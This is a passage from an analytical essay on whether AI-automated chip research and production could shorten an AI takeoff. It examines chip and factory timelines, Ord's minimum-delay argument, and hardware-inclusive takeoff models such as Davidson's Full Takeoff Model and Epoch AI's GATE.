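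Total growth in compute isn't enough to identify its cause, however, because a company can get more compute by spending more, renting chips that others were using, or buying better ones. If AI is speeding up hardware research, chips should start to improve much faster than their historical rate. If it is speeding up chip production, factories should also take less time to build and to reach full output. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of databases with updates as recent as November 2026, tracks chip sales, performance, energy efficiency and price-performance. Prices alone could mislead, because they also rise when chips are scarce. In May, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% in 2026, and thought that demand from Anthropic and OpenAI was the most likely cause. Performance per chip and per watt are better measures of progress in hardware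 research, because a shortage doesn't change them.

Researchers can use data from before AC to test the projection's early years, but those data provide little evidence of how much an AC or a SAR would speed up chip research. The most useful evidence would come from a chip company that had given most of its design work to AI. Researchers could measure how much faster its chips improved and how many months passed before AI companies had the extra computing power.

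## How soon could automated hardware work deliver more compute?

Automated hardware work can shorten a takeoff only if the extra computing power arrives before the takeoff ends. AI first has to become good enough to do the work, and companies then have to turn the results into chips running in a data centre. At today's pace, that second step takes ten months to two years for a finished chip design and three to five years for a new factory.

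### The jobs and the delays

The three feedback loops that Forethought describes differ in which jobs AI must take over and in how soon the results help build the next AI.

In the software loop, AI does the work of all the technical staff at AI companies. Training a new model takes about three months, although companies can fine-tune an existing one much faster.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the desk work of research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced chips; and ASML, whose lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. Factories then need months to adopt the new technology and many more months to produce a useful number of chips.

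In the chip production loop, AI and robots also do the physical work, from mining raw materials to running factories, and each new factory takes years to build.

Forethought expects AI to automate the loops in that order. AI companies have the most reason to start with software, because they can generate training data for their own kind of work, see exactly how their staff do it, and get results soonest. Chip research comes later because it relies on unwritten know-how and physical experiments. Production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and Forethought notes that robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

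The middle loop covers work with very different delays. Nvidia can often send a new chip design to an existing factory without waiting for anything else to change. If ASML invents a better lithography machine, someone has to build it and install it in a factory before it can print chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, estimates that it would take decades to design a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to make today's most advanced chips. Even if an AI automated all chip research at once, the results would arrive over many years.

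Forethought's figure of three months for training is at the low end of current practice. Epoch AI's Sevilla and Edelman think three to six months is reasonable for a large training run. Longer runs are possible but usually not worthwhile, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a company that starts later can train faster. A long run also delays turning the model into a product. The case for short runs would be stronger during a takeoff, when a six-month-old algorithm might be badly out of date.

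### From a finished design to a powered data centre

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a good example of where the time goes in developing a chip, because many of its dates are public. It is mainly for running AI models, not training them. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, dates the start of the project to the middle of 2024. It dates the tape-out, when the designers send the finished design to the factory, to November 2025, about 16 months after the first hiring. OpenAI (2026) puts the time from initial design to tape-out at nine months.

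After tape-out, the factory has to print the circuits on wafers, the discs of silicon that it later cuts into chips. By late August 2026, OpenAI's engineers had been testing working chips for three months, so the first ones arrived about six months after tape-out. OpenAI plans to start using Jalapeño in its data centres by the end of 2026, but production will increase gradually during 2027, with most of the output coming at the end of that year.

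Most Jalapeño chips will therefore arrive about two years after tape-out and 34 months after the initial design. An AI that produced the same design instantly would have saved nine of those 34 months.

Nvidia is faster. Its Rubin chip reached tape-out in October 2025, and Rubin systems were starting to ship to customers ten months later, according to Shan and colleagues. Reaching full output takes more time. In a news report reposted on the chip-industry site SemiWiki, a TSMC vice president said the company now has to take production of a new AI chip from zero to its peak in three quarters, 30% less time than before. If that increase began with the first shipments, an experienced company would need about 19 months from tape-out to peak output.

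Even a chip already in full production takes months to pass through the supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the logic die, the part that does the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. Packaging joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory about eight weeks before shipment. A change to the logic die would therefore take at least four months to reach customers, even without testing.

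The chip then needs a data centre with electricity. OpenAI is currently short of power, not money or floor space. Shan and colleagues report that grid connections repeatedly take longer than construction or hardware delivery, which is why xAI's Colossus 2 data centre relies heavily on its own generators. The delay varies by site but tends to be longer for larger projects. Epoch AI estimates an extra year for each tenfold increase in compute, but that figure covers the whole planning process, including these delays.

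Companies can partly avoid this wait with more efficient chips. If a new chip does twice the work per watt, a company can double its computing power by replacing its old chips, without needing more electricity. An AI that improves chip efficiency could therefore help sooner than one that only helps make more chips.

### How long a new factory takes

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told analysts in 2026 that a new chip factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, according to SemiWiki. That makes three to five years in total. Wei was answering a question about customers who might go elsewhere, and as head of the leading manufacturer, he has an interest in making the business sound hard to enter.

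TSMC's schedule is broadly consistent with this, though some of its dates look quicker. In April, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that construction of the company's second factory in Arizona was complete. Volume production there will begin only in the second half of 2027, at least 14 months later. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that in October TSMC announced another factory in Tainan, where it already has several, with production due in the first half of 2028. That is less than two years after the announcement, but TSMC may have begun preparing earlier, and it will still have to ramp up production afterwards.

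Judging by the Arizona factory, faster construction would probably remove only part of the delay. After the building is finished, workers have to install the machines and get them to produce good chips reliably. To automate the whole chip production loop, robots would have to do the delicate installation and repair work as well as the construction, along with the mining and transport that supply the factory. Even without robots, AI could help sooner by directing human technicians, finding faults and planning the work.

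A new manufacturing process takes longer than a factory that uses an existing one. In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that developing a process such as the company's forthcoming A14, building the capacity and ramping it up now takes five to seven years. Compared with TSMC's current 2-nanometre process, A14 will run 10 to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. It will also fit almost 20% more circuitry into the same area. (Names such as "2-nanometre" label generations of the process; smaller numbers are newer.)

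Those gains are modest for so much time and money. If AI tripled the speed of process research but each new process still improved on the last by the same amount, the effect on a five-year takeoff would be small. Automated process research would have to find larger improvements, not just reach the planned ones sooner, to matter much in that time.

Lithography machines and other tools also have to be ready when the building is. In July, TSMC's finance chief said that the company plans with its toolmakers well in advance and foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion. Three months earlier, Wei had said that TSMC was trying hard to speed up equipment deliveries and that chip supply was still very tight. Both can be true, because an expansion can be on schedule and still be too small to meet demand. A takeoff could raise demand far above what anyone had planned for, and toolmakers would then have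 to expand their own factories before they could supply enough equipment.

Because of these delays, companies will have to decide to build most of the factories that supply chips in the first three years after AC before it arrives. TSMC said in July that it was building 13 advanced chip and packaging factories in Taiwan over the next several years. It also raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. If AC arrived in 2029, the number of chips available in 2030 would depend more on investments like these than on AI-run construction.

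### The supply limit keeps moving

Speeding up one stage of chip production doesn't help if the shortage is at another stage. In 2025, the shortages were in advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value that year, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic dies. AI companies could in principle have bought plenty more logic wafers from phone and computer makers.

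Packaging capacity has since grown quickly. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection of 120,000 to 140,000 by the end of 2026, roughly nine times the 2023 level. The note also forecasts that the packaging shortfall will shrink from about 20% to 10% during 2026, and identifies memory as the tightest limit now.

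Advanced wafers have also become scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* attributes this mainly to Nvidia's move to a 3-nanometre process for Rubin, though Google's and Amazon's chips add to the demand. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. He expected them to slow the growth of production after that, from 65% to about 25% a year. The shortage seems to have come earlier than he expected, although a shortage of 3-nanometre wafers is narrower than a shortage of all advanced wafers.

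The expansion of packaging shows that parts of the supply chain can grow ninefold in three years without an AC, if there is enough money and the work is easier than building a wafer factory. But even if AI doubled packaging output, memory would still limit the number of finished chips. To raise that number, AI would have to speed up all the scarce steps together, or designers would have to create chips that need less of whatever is scarce.

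### Gains that need no new factory

AI could increase computing power in several ways without waiting for a building.

The fastest way to get more compute is to write better code for existing chips. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño's throughput more than doubled in some settings in under two weeks as OpenAI improved the software. Jalapeño was a new chip with immature software, so older chips probably have less to gain. Within the three loops, better code counts as a software improvement, so a forecast that already includes it as software progress shouldn't count it again as hardware progress.

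Designers can also revise an existing chip. By August 2026, nine months after the factory received the first version of Jalapeño, OpenAI had a second version in the factory with about 25% more performance per watt.

A new design on an existing process can do more. Shan and colleagues estimate that a Rubin system delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of an older Nvidia system, the GB200, at a comparable stage of its software. Part of that gain comes from Rubin's newer 3-nanometre process, but TSMC had been making 3-nanometre chips since late 2022, so Nvidia was using process research that others had finished years earlier. TSMC's 2-nanometre process has been in volume production since the end of 2025 and accounted for only 3% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If AC arrives in the next few years, chip designers will probably still have unused process improvements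 available.

Factories can get more out of their machines too. TSMC is converting equipment from its 5-nanometre process to make 3-nanometre chips, and raising the number of wafers each factory produces. It could also make a larger share of its chips for AI. If AI companies had bought all the most advanced logic dies in 2025, they would have had about eight times as many as they did. That is an upper bound, since there was no packaging or memory for the extra dies, and AI's share of wafers has probably risen since. Still, it suggests that a company with an AC, and the income from selling it, could get more chips fastest by outbidding phone makers, which doesn't require automating hardware work.

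Yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work, can't exceed 100%, which limits how much raising it can increase output. The TSMC vice president said that packaging already has to succeed more than 90% of the time to avoid losses. If AI raised a 90% yield to 100%, output would rise by only 11%. A new process that starts with poor yields has more room for improvement, so AI might help more by shortening the time it takes to reach high yields than by improving yields at a mature factory.

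### What AI does in chip design today

AI has begun to speed up chip design, but it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI credits its models with helping the Jalapeño chip's designers explore options, spend less time on checking and optimise the arithmetic circuits. It says AI assistance reduced the area of the chip's matrix engine by 10% and of its vector units by 8%. If those two parts took up half the chip, the whole chip would be about 4 to 5% smaller.

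Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* says it is unclear whether the companies used AI extensively. OpenAI also had an experienced partner in Broadcom, spent heavily, and designed the chip from scratch, with no older products to stay compatible with. Nobody has published a comparison with a similar team working without AI, so we can't tell from the nine-month schedule how much of the speed came from the models.

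OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems on three public models. Shan and colleagues watched the benchmark runs in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. Shan and colleagues consider Nvidia's Rubin a fairer comparison because it and Jalapeño both use the latest memory. Jalapeño still did more work per megawatt than Rubin in their comparison, at nearly the same cost per unit of output. These results are evidence that the design is good, but they don't show how much AI contributed to it.

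OpenAI's evidence on programming is more direct, because AI and people did the same task. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code for Jalapeño ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. If those parts took half the running time, the whole model would run about 20 to 29% faster. This is a company's report about its own product, but it suggests AI can already beat specialists at a narrow piece of hardware-related work.

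Chen argues in a personal blog post, *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, that chip development could take a third of the time it takes today. Chen describes design problems that used to take weeks but that teams can now often fix within days. In April 2025, Dean was much more cautious about the overall effect, forecasting that AI would raise the efficiency of the average new chip to 2.4 times that of Nvidia's H100 by the end of 2027, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend. That is an improvement of only 9%, partly because Dean thought AI companies would direct most of their automated research elsewhere.

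Both views can be right. Designing a chip like Jalapeño three times as fast, in three months instead of nine, would cut the time from the initial design to the bulk of the output from 34 months to 28, or by less than a fifth.

There is much less evidence on manufacturing. TSMC reports steady gains in productivity, but those gains have many possible causes. Forethought's judgement that robotics is progressing slowly seems reasonable, but it dates from March 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI. A forecaster should be less sure about when robots could build a chip factory than about when AI could design a chip.

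### Why a minimum delay limits growth

Even if AI did all the work, each feedback loop would still have a generation time. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, shows that this delay determines how explosive a loop can become.

Ord illustrates the idea with a simple model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose that AI does all the research needed to make computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on these computers, so they now work twice as fast and complete the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months. The total time is:

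2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

The sum of this infinite series does not exceed four, so in theory computers become infinitely fast after four years. Solomonoff's result depends on every loop taking half as long as the one before.

If loops have a minimum length, and each multiplies speed by a finite amount, growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date. For example, a company whose loops take at least six months can complete no more than eight in four years, however clever its AI becomes, so its speed after four years is still finite. Ord proves that, in general, growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if loop times shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite.

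The table applies different minimum delays to Solomonoff's example. Each completed loop doubles computing speed.

| Years since the start | Every loop takes 2 years | Loops shorten to 1 year | Loops shorten to 6 months | Loops keep halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2× | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 4 | 4× | 8× | 16× | Infinite |
| 6 | 8× | 32× | 256× | – |
| 10 | 32× | 512× | 65,536× | – |

A minimum delay of six months instead of one year makes no difference in the first two years, but after ten years it makes computers 128 times as fast. The shortest delay that companies can achieve therefore matters a great deal for long takeoffs and hardly at all for short ones.

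Progress can be fast even with a minimum generation time, because Ord's argument limits how many loops can happen, not how much each one achieves. A one-year loop that improves chips tenfold is equivalent to a doubling every 3.6 months. If every loop brings the same percentage improvement, growth becomes exponential, which Ord thinks is quite plausible. If the percentage keeps rising, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. How much each loop achieves depends on the returns to hardware research.

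Solomonoff's model also leaves out the cost of developing chips, which has risen with every past generation. Ord points out that progress has needed more and more researchers and capital, and that chips have physical limits. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold before it nears a basic limit on energy efficiency. In the table, the company with one-year loops would pass a hundredfold improvement after eight years. It would then need a different kind of chip, and probably different factories, to go further.

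The strongest reason to expect much shorter delays is that AI can work on shortening them. Forethought argues that the fastest loops will be automated first and that the resulting AI will invent quicker ways to build factories and produce chips. In one of its scenarios, a software intelligence explosion lasting months improves technology so much that the hardware loops start out very fast. As evidence that physics allows this, Forethought notes that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days. But it acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and that flexible computing hardware might take longer to make.

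This argument is better at showing that today's delays are not permanent than at predicting when they will shorten. An AI that knew how to build a factory in six months would still need somebody to build the first one with existing machines and suppliers. Ord expects every loop to have some minimum delay that further improvements can't remove. Also, in the slow runs that hardware automation is supposed to speed up, the software explosion has faded, so there may be no vastly superhuman AI to redesign the supply chain.

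### Two, five and ten years after AC

Current delays give a rough estimate of how many times each kind of work could complete its loop after AC. For a new chip, the table combines Jalapeño's nine months of design with Rubin's ten months from tape-out to first shipments.

| Work | One loop at today's pace | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 3–6 months | 4–8 | 10–20 | 20–40 |
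| New chip design, to first shipments | 19 months | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| New factory, to full output | 3–5 years | 0 | 1 | 2–3 |
| New process, to full output | 5–7 years | 0 | 0–1 | 1–2 |

Companies release products more often than this, because they start the next one before the last is finished. OpenAI says Jalapeño's second generation is already deep in development. A full loop takes longer, since the new chips have to reach an AI company and help it build a better AI before that AI can design the next chip.

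Within two years of AC, most of the extra computing power would come from better code, better use of existing factories and perhaps one generation of AI-designed chips. To estimate how much that generation would add, we can assume that its design is ready for the factory three months after AC, first shipments follow ten months later, and production peaks nine months after that. This is roughly equivalent to switching all production to the new chips 18 months after AC. We also assume that each new chip is twice as good as it would otherwise have been, and that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.3-fold a year anyway, as Epoch AI projects.

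Two years after AC, total computing power is then only about a third higher than it would have been, or little more than a tenth of an order of magnitude, because most of the chips in use are older. Even this assumes a lot, since an AI only has to be able to replace programmers to count as an AC, and doesn't have to be able to replace chip designers. An AI that could do all the desk work of chip research would be well on the way to TED-AI.

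By five years after AC, the same generation of chips has nearly doubled total compute. If chip quality doubles again two years after the first doubling, the total is 3.4 times what it would have been, a gain of about half an order of magnitude. The hypothetical company in the earlier example gained an order of magnitude a year from the second year on, or three orders of magnitude by this point. Better chip designs alone seem unlikely to deliver that much. Factories ordered when AC arrived would also reach full output between the third and fifth years, and AI could speed up their installation and ramp-up. A manufacturing process that AI invented after AC would probably not reach volume production by year five unless AI had shortened the five to seven years this usually takes.

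Even at today's pace, ten years is long enough for companies to complete two or three rounds of factory building and bring at least one new process into full production. They could order the later factories after learning what AI-designed chips and tools can do. If robots could do most of the physical work by the middle of that decade, they would have several years to build factories and make more robots. If they couldn't, human workers would still limit how fast chip production grew, though AI would have had ten years to make them more productive.

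## What do models that include hardware predict?

Counting design cycles and factories gives a rough idea of when AI could deliver more compute, but not of how much the extra compute would speed up the next round. Estimating that speedup requires a model that includes hardware, which most takeoff models leave out.

Some modellers hold compute fixed, which isolates the effect of software. The AI Futures Project did this in its takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, and so did Davidson and Houlden in 2025. Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

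In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also hold compute fixed in their baseline model. They estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From the productivity gains reported for AI engineers, they roughly estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they say it has been rising.

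Other models, including the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model, let compute grow, but on a path the modellers choose in advance. In most of METR's simulations, research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035, but the extra research doesn't change the compute schedule. In the runs with the fastest automation, each human or AI coder ends up with much less compute than a coder has today.

Only a few models let AI affect the supply of compute. They do so in different ways, and these differences affect takeoff length more than the models' main results suggest.

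### The Full Takeoff Model

Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, published Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds in 2023. Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. To find out, he built the Full Takeoff Model, which splits the effective compute of the largest training run into three factors:

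effective compute = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × dollars spent

AI can speed up software and hardware research, and it can make the economy grow, which helps pay for larger training runs.

For hardware, Davidson uses the same type of equation as the AI Futures Model uses for software. We can write the relationship in terms of the returns to research, r:

computing power per dollar ∝ (total research input to date)^r

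If r is 5, a dollar buys 32 times as much computing power (five doublings) each time the world's cumulative chip research doubles.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labour and AI running on effective compute. As training runs grow, AI can do more of the tasks in each area, but people still do the rest, which limits how fast total output can rise. Chip research therefore speeds up gradually, starting long before AI could replace every chip researcher. Davidson assumes that research tasks are somewhat easier to automate than tasks in the wider economy.

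Davidson acknowledges that the framework ignores lags between developing and deploying AIs, as well as other delays. That omission matters because the model's typical takeoff lasts about three years, and even an experienced company takes about 19 months to get a new chip from initial design to first shipments.

#### With and without automation

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them. In his model, crossing that gap takes about 12 years with human investment alone, but about five with AI automation.

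This comparison is the closest the older literature comes to testing the effect of hardware automation, but it switches automation on or off for software research, hardware research and economic growth together. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much hardware might contribute. Crossing four orders of magnitude in 12 years means an average of 0.33 orders of magnitude a year, and crossing them in five means 0.8, so automation adds 0.47 a year. If hardware research accounted for a third of that, removing it would lengthen the takeoff from five years to a little over six. If it accounted for half, the takeoff would last about seven years. These figures ignore the way each kind of progress speeds up the others, but they suggest that hardware automation would have shortened Davidson's central scenario by a year or two, and that much of the speedup would have come from software and spending.

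Davidson then ran the model many times with different inputs and adjusted the results by hand to allow for the missing lags and for sudden jumps in ability that the model can't represent. The table gives the number of years within which each share of takeoffs finishes.

| Share of takeoffs | Simulation: all cognitive tasks | Davidson's own estimate: all cognitive tasks | Simulation: software and hardware research tasks |
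|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 |

The simulations include only futures in which AI can automate everything by 2100. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a later set of runs with a median of 3.6 years for all cognitive tasks.

Long takeoffs are still common in these results, even though AI speeds up chip research throughout. A fifth of the simulated takeoffs last longer than 7.6 years. Davidson's adjustments left the median almost unchanged but raised the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20. Better chips contribute little to the shortest takeoffs. According to Davidson, takeoffs under a year happen mostly when the gap is small and a developer can cross it quickly by putting a larger share of the world's existing chips into one training run.

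#### Why three years here is not three years from AC to TED-AI

Davidson's median of about three years is not directly comparable to a forecast of the time from AC to TED-AI, because the two measure different periods.

Davidson measures takeoff from the point when AI could readily automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. An AC has to replace the coding staff of one company. It might arrive before Davidson's starting point or well after it. We can't tell which without knowing how well an AI that excels at coding does at other cognitive work, such as accounting and teaching.

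The endpoints also differ. Unlike the test for TED-AI, Davidson's definition requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does the tasks and counts the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber working out what is wrong with a pipe.

The figures for research tasks seem more relevant, because AC and SAR are also about research. However, the 4.3-year median counts from when AI could do only 20% of the research tasks, which could easily happen while companies still need human coders. Part of the 4.3 years would then fall before AC.

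The model is also nearly four years old. Its results are more useful for showing that a takeoff can still be long when hardware is included than for predicting when today's companies will reach a given milestone.

### Why each doubling of chip research has paid so well

Hardware research has a large effect in these models because its past returns have been high. Davidson estimated r from how much graphics processors, the chips most AI runs on, improved between 2006 and 2022. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model that uses this estimate, reports it as about 5.2, with a range from 4.3 to 7.1.

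Returns to software research seem to be much lower. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) lists estimates of 1.4 for the efficiency of training image-recognition systems, 1.1 for linear programming and 0.8 for computer chess. After allowing for improved capabilities and limited experiment compute, Davidson and Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

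The hardware figure, r = 5, counts every input to research, including laboratories and equipment, which an AI that supplies only cognitive labour doesn't double. Forethought assumes that cognitive labour makes up 60% of the inputs, so doubling it alone has 0.6 times the effect of doubling everything, and r falls to 3.

Forethought then estimates that r might double to 6, because better chips let a company train a more capable AI as well as run more copies of it. Chip improvements get harder to find over time, which might bring r back down to 4. Some experts also think the current way of making chips is nearing its physical limits, so Forethought lowers its estimate again, without giving a number, and concludes that r is still comfortably above 1.

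The 60% is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on its exact value. Before the later adjustments, r would fall below 1 only if cognitive labour were less than a fifth of all inputs. Extrapolating from past data worries me more. Chips improved between 2006 and 2022 with the help of new factories and manufacturing processes, and researchers learned from each before designing the next. We can't tell from this data what would happen if the thinking sped up enormously and the rest didn't.

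High returns also don't guarantee fast progress. If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past, the five doublings take about 13 years. Suppose AI raises research effort tenfold and keeps it there. If ten times as many researchers get ten times as much done, the five doublings take about two years. But researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. *GATE* starts from an exponent of 0.4 for research labour, which means ten times the effort produces only 2.5 times the progress at first. The five doublings then take about six years. The value of r is almost the same in both cases, so we can use r to predict whether a loop will accelerate but not how long it will take to matter.

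### Chips in a model of the whole economy

Epoch AI built *GATE* to study how AI automation would affect economic growth. In the model, an imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output to consume and how much to invest in chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. As effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, output rises, and the planner has more to invest.

Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of computations a year that a dollar of hardware provides. It improves according to:

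growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ determines how quickly improvements become harder to find, and λ determines how much extra spending helps. AI researchers don't appear in the equation, so AI helps chip research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on it.

At the default settings, spending more on research speeds up hardware progress only a little. With λ at 0.14, doubling the budget speeds it up by about 10%. The model starts with $100 billion a year of hardware research spending. Raising that a hundredfold to $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's current output, would not quite double the pace.

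The exponent is this low because Epoch AI multiplied the 0.4 for research labour by 0.35, assuming that the number of researchers grows more slowly than the budget. That seems reasonable when researchers are human and hard to hire, but it would not apply if a company could add AI researchers by running more copies. Without the 0.35, a hundredfold increase in spending would speed up hardware progress more than sixfold.

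Users can raise λ to represent more automated research, and Epoch AI chose spending as the input partly for that flexibility. But at its default settings, the model probably understates what AI could do for chip research. It also has no separate setting for AI's contribution. Lowering the returns to hardware research weakens human and AI research together, so the result wouldn't show how much of a takeoff's speed comes from automating hardware research.

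#### Limits on better chips and more chips

The treatment of chip supply is the more useful part of *GATE* here, because it shows several ways hardware improvements can take time to affect total compute.

Hardware efficiency has a ceiling, set by default at 100,000 times its starting level. Each tenfold improvement towards it removes a fifth of the original growth rate, on top of the slowdown from ideas getting harder to find.

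Better chip designs also affect only new purchases, while better software works on existing chips. The model assumes that 30% of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Suppose the world is spending just enough to keep its total compute constant when the efficiency of new chips suddenly doubles. If spending stays the same, total compute is 26% higher after one year, 45% higher after two and 78% higher after five. A doubling of software efficiency would have doubled effective compute immediately. (When companies are expanding quickly, new chips make up more of the total, and the lag is shorter.)

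The planner can speed things up by buying more chips, but rapid expansion costs more per chip. Epoch AI assumes the cost rises more than quadratically with the rate of investment. The table uses the model's formula with an exponent of 3 and an adjustment time of one year. I chose both values to make the arithmetic easy.

| New chips in one year, as a share of existing compute | Cost per chip, compared with slow expansion |
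|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times |
| 300% | 7 times |

Finally, the planet can get rid of only so much of the heat that computers produce. Epoch AI bases the limit on 1% of the solar energy that the Earth receives. Usable compute levels off at about 200 million times what a trillion dollars' worth of chips could do at the starting efficiency. That limit is too high to affect the time from AC to TED-AI in most futures.

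One reason Epoch AI gives for making expansion expensive in its model is that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. But the equation for the chip stock includes no delay, so a planner who pays enough gets the chips at once, even if no factory exists to make them. Epoch AI's figure is also shorter than the three to five years TSMC's chief executive gave for building a factory and bringing it to full production.

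Unlike real companies, the planner in the basic version also knows in advance how much compute it will take to automate each share of tasks, so it can invest at the right time. Chip companies would have to bet billions of dollars on when an AC will arrive. Epoch AI offers optional settings that make the planner uncertain or lead it to undervalue research, both of which would tend to reduce investment.

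Another problem with using the results to estimate takeoff length is that the model doesn't distinguish between cognitive and manual tasks, although Epoch AI acknowledges that AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. In the model, an AI that can do 80% of tasks may be doing much of the work in a chip factory, but a real AI with similar office skills could still depend on human technicians.

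The model lets users explore assumptions by setting the inputs themselves, and its milestones don't include AC or TED-AI. It therefore doesn't give a single takeoff length to compare with other forecasts.

### When do the loops add up to explosive growth?

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for explosive (faster than exponential) growth rather than simulating one possible economy in detail. In its model, research in one field can make research in another more productive, and higher output pays for more research of every kind.

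We can reach a simplified version of the condition in a few steps.

1. Suppose AI does all software research. If better software halves the compute each AI needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.
2. Doubling the research input doubles software efficiency r_S times, where r_S is the return to software research. One doubling of the AI workforce therefore leads to r_S further doublings. Growth speeds up if r_S is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.
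3. Now let the same AIs do all hardware research too. Doubling their number also doubles computing power per dollar r_H times, and a company can run more AIs for the same money. The total effect is r_S + r_H.
4. If AI does only a share, a, of hardware research, doubling the AI workforce adds only about a doublings of hardware research input. The contribution from hardware shrinks to a × r_H.
5. A larger AI workforce also raises economic output, which pays for more chips and more research. Call the extra doublings from this e.

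Growth is explosive if:

r_S + (a × r_H) + e > 1

Forethought adds up the returns of its feedback loops in the same way.

Because hardware returns are high, a little automation of chip research can make a difference. Suppose r_S is 0.8, so that a takeoff driven by software alone would slow down. If r_H is 5 and AI does 5% of hardware research, hardware contributes 0.25. The sum is then 1.05, enough for growth to accelerate even without the economic feedback. (These are illustrative values and not the ones in the paper.)

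The same arithmetic can be applied to Cunningham and colleagues' estimate. If AI's current contribution to research is 9% per index point and the threshold is 15%, the software loop has about 0.6 of the strength it needs, and other loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4. If r_H is 5, AI could supply that by doing 8% of hardware research. This calculation combines two different models, so only the rough size of the result is meaningful. Still, it suggests that a test of software alone could miss an acceleration that software and hardware produce together.

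Step 4 assumes that more AI work can partly make up for a lack of human work. If AI did 5% of the tasks in chip research and the other 95% were all essential, doubling the number of AIs would add almost nothing once the 5% was finished. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The speed of automation then matters at least as much as the share of tasks AI does at the start.

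Cunningham and colleagues raise a different difficulty, which is that narrow abilities, such as finding improvements to algorithms, could accelerate while the broad abilities that make AI valuable elsewhere lag behind. An explosive loop in AI research could then produce a SAR long before a TED-AI, particularly if chip design were one of the lagging abilities.

### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the work in other sectors. Under these assumptions, the model reaches a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years.

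Nobody expects a literal singularity. Ord explains that a singularity in a model of AI progress usually marks the point by which something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, must have taken over. The result still shows that a small amount of automation outside software can accompany very fast growth. Measuring how much difference the 5% made would require a second simulation with software automation alone.

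Ord showed that minimum loop times rule out infinite growth, so given this result, the simulation can't have a minimum delay in every loop. It belongs to a family of models in which an improvement starts speeding up research as soon as it appears.

Ord describes putting the delay back by letting the growth rate depend on how capable AI was some time ago. In the table, I do this for a very simple model of my own, in which the growth rate is proportional to AI's capability and starts at about 17% a year. Without a delay, the model reaches a singularity after exactly six years.

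| Delay before an improvement speeds up research | AI capability after six years | Years until capability is 100 times its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| None | Infinite | 5.9 |
| 3 months | 11 times the start | 6.8 |
| 2 years | 3.6 times the start | 10.3 |

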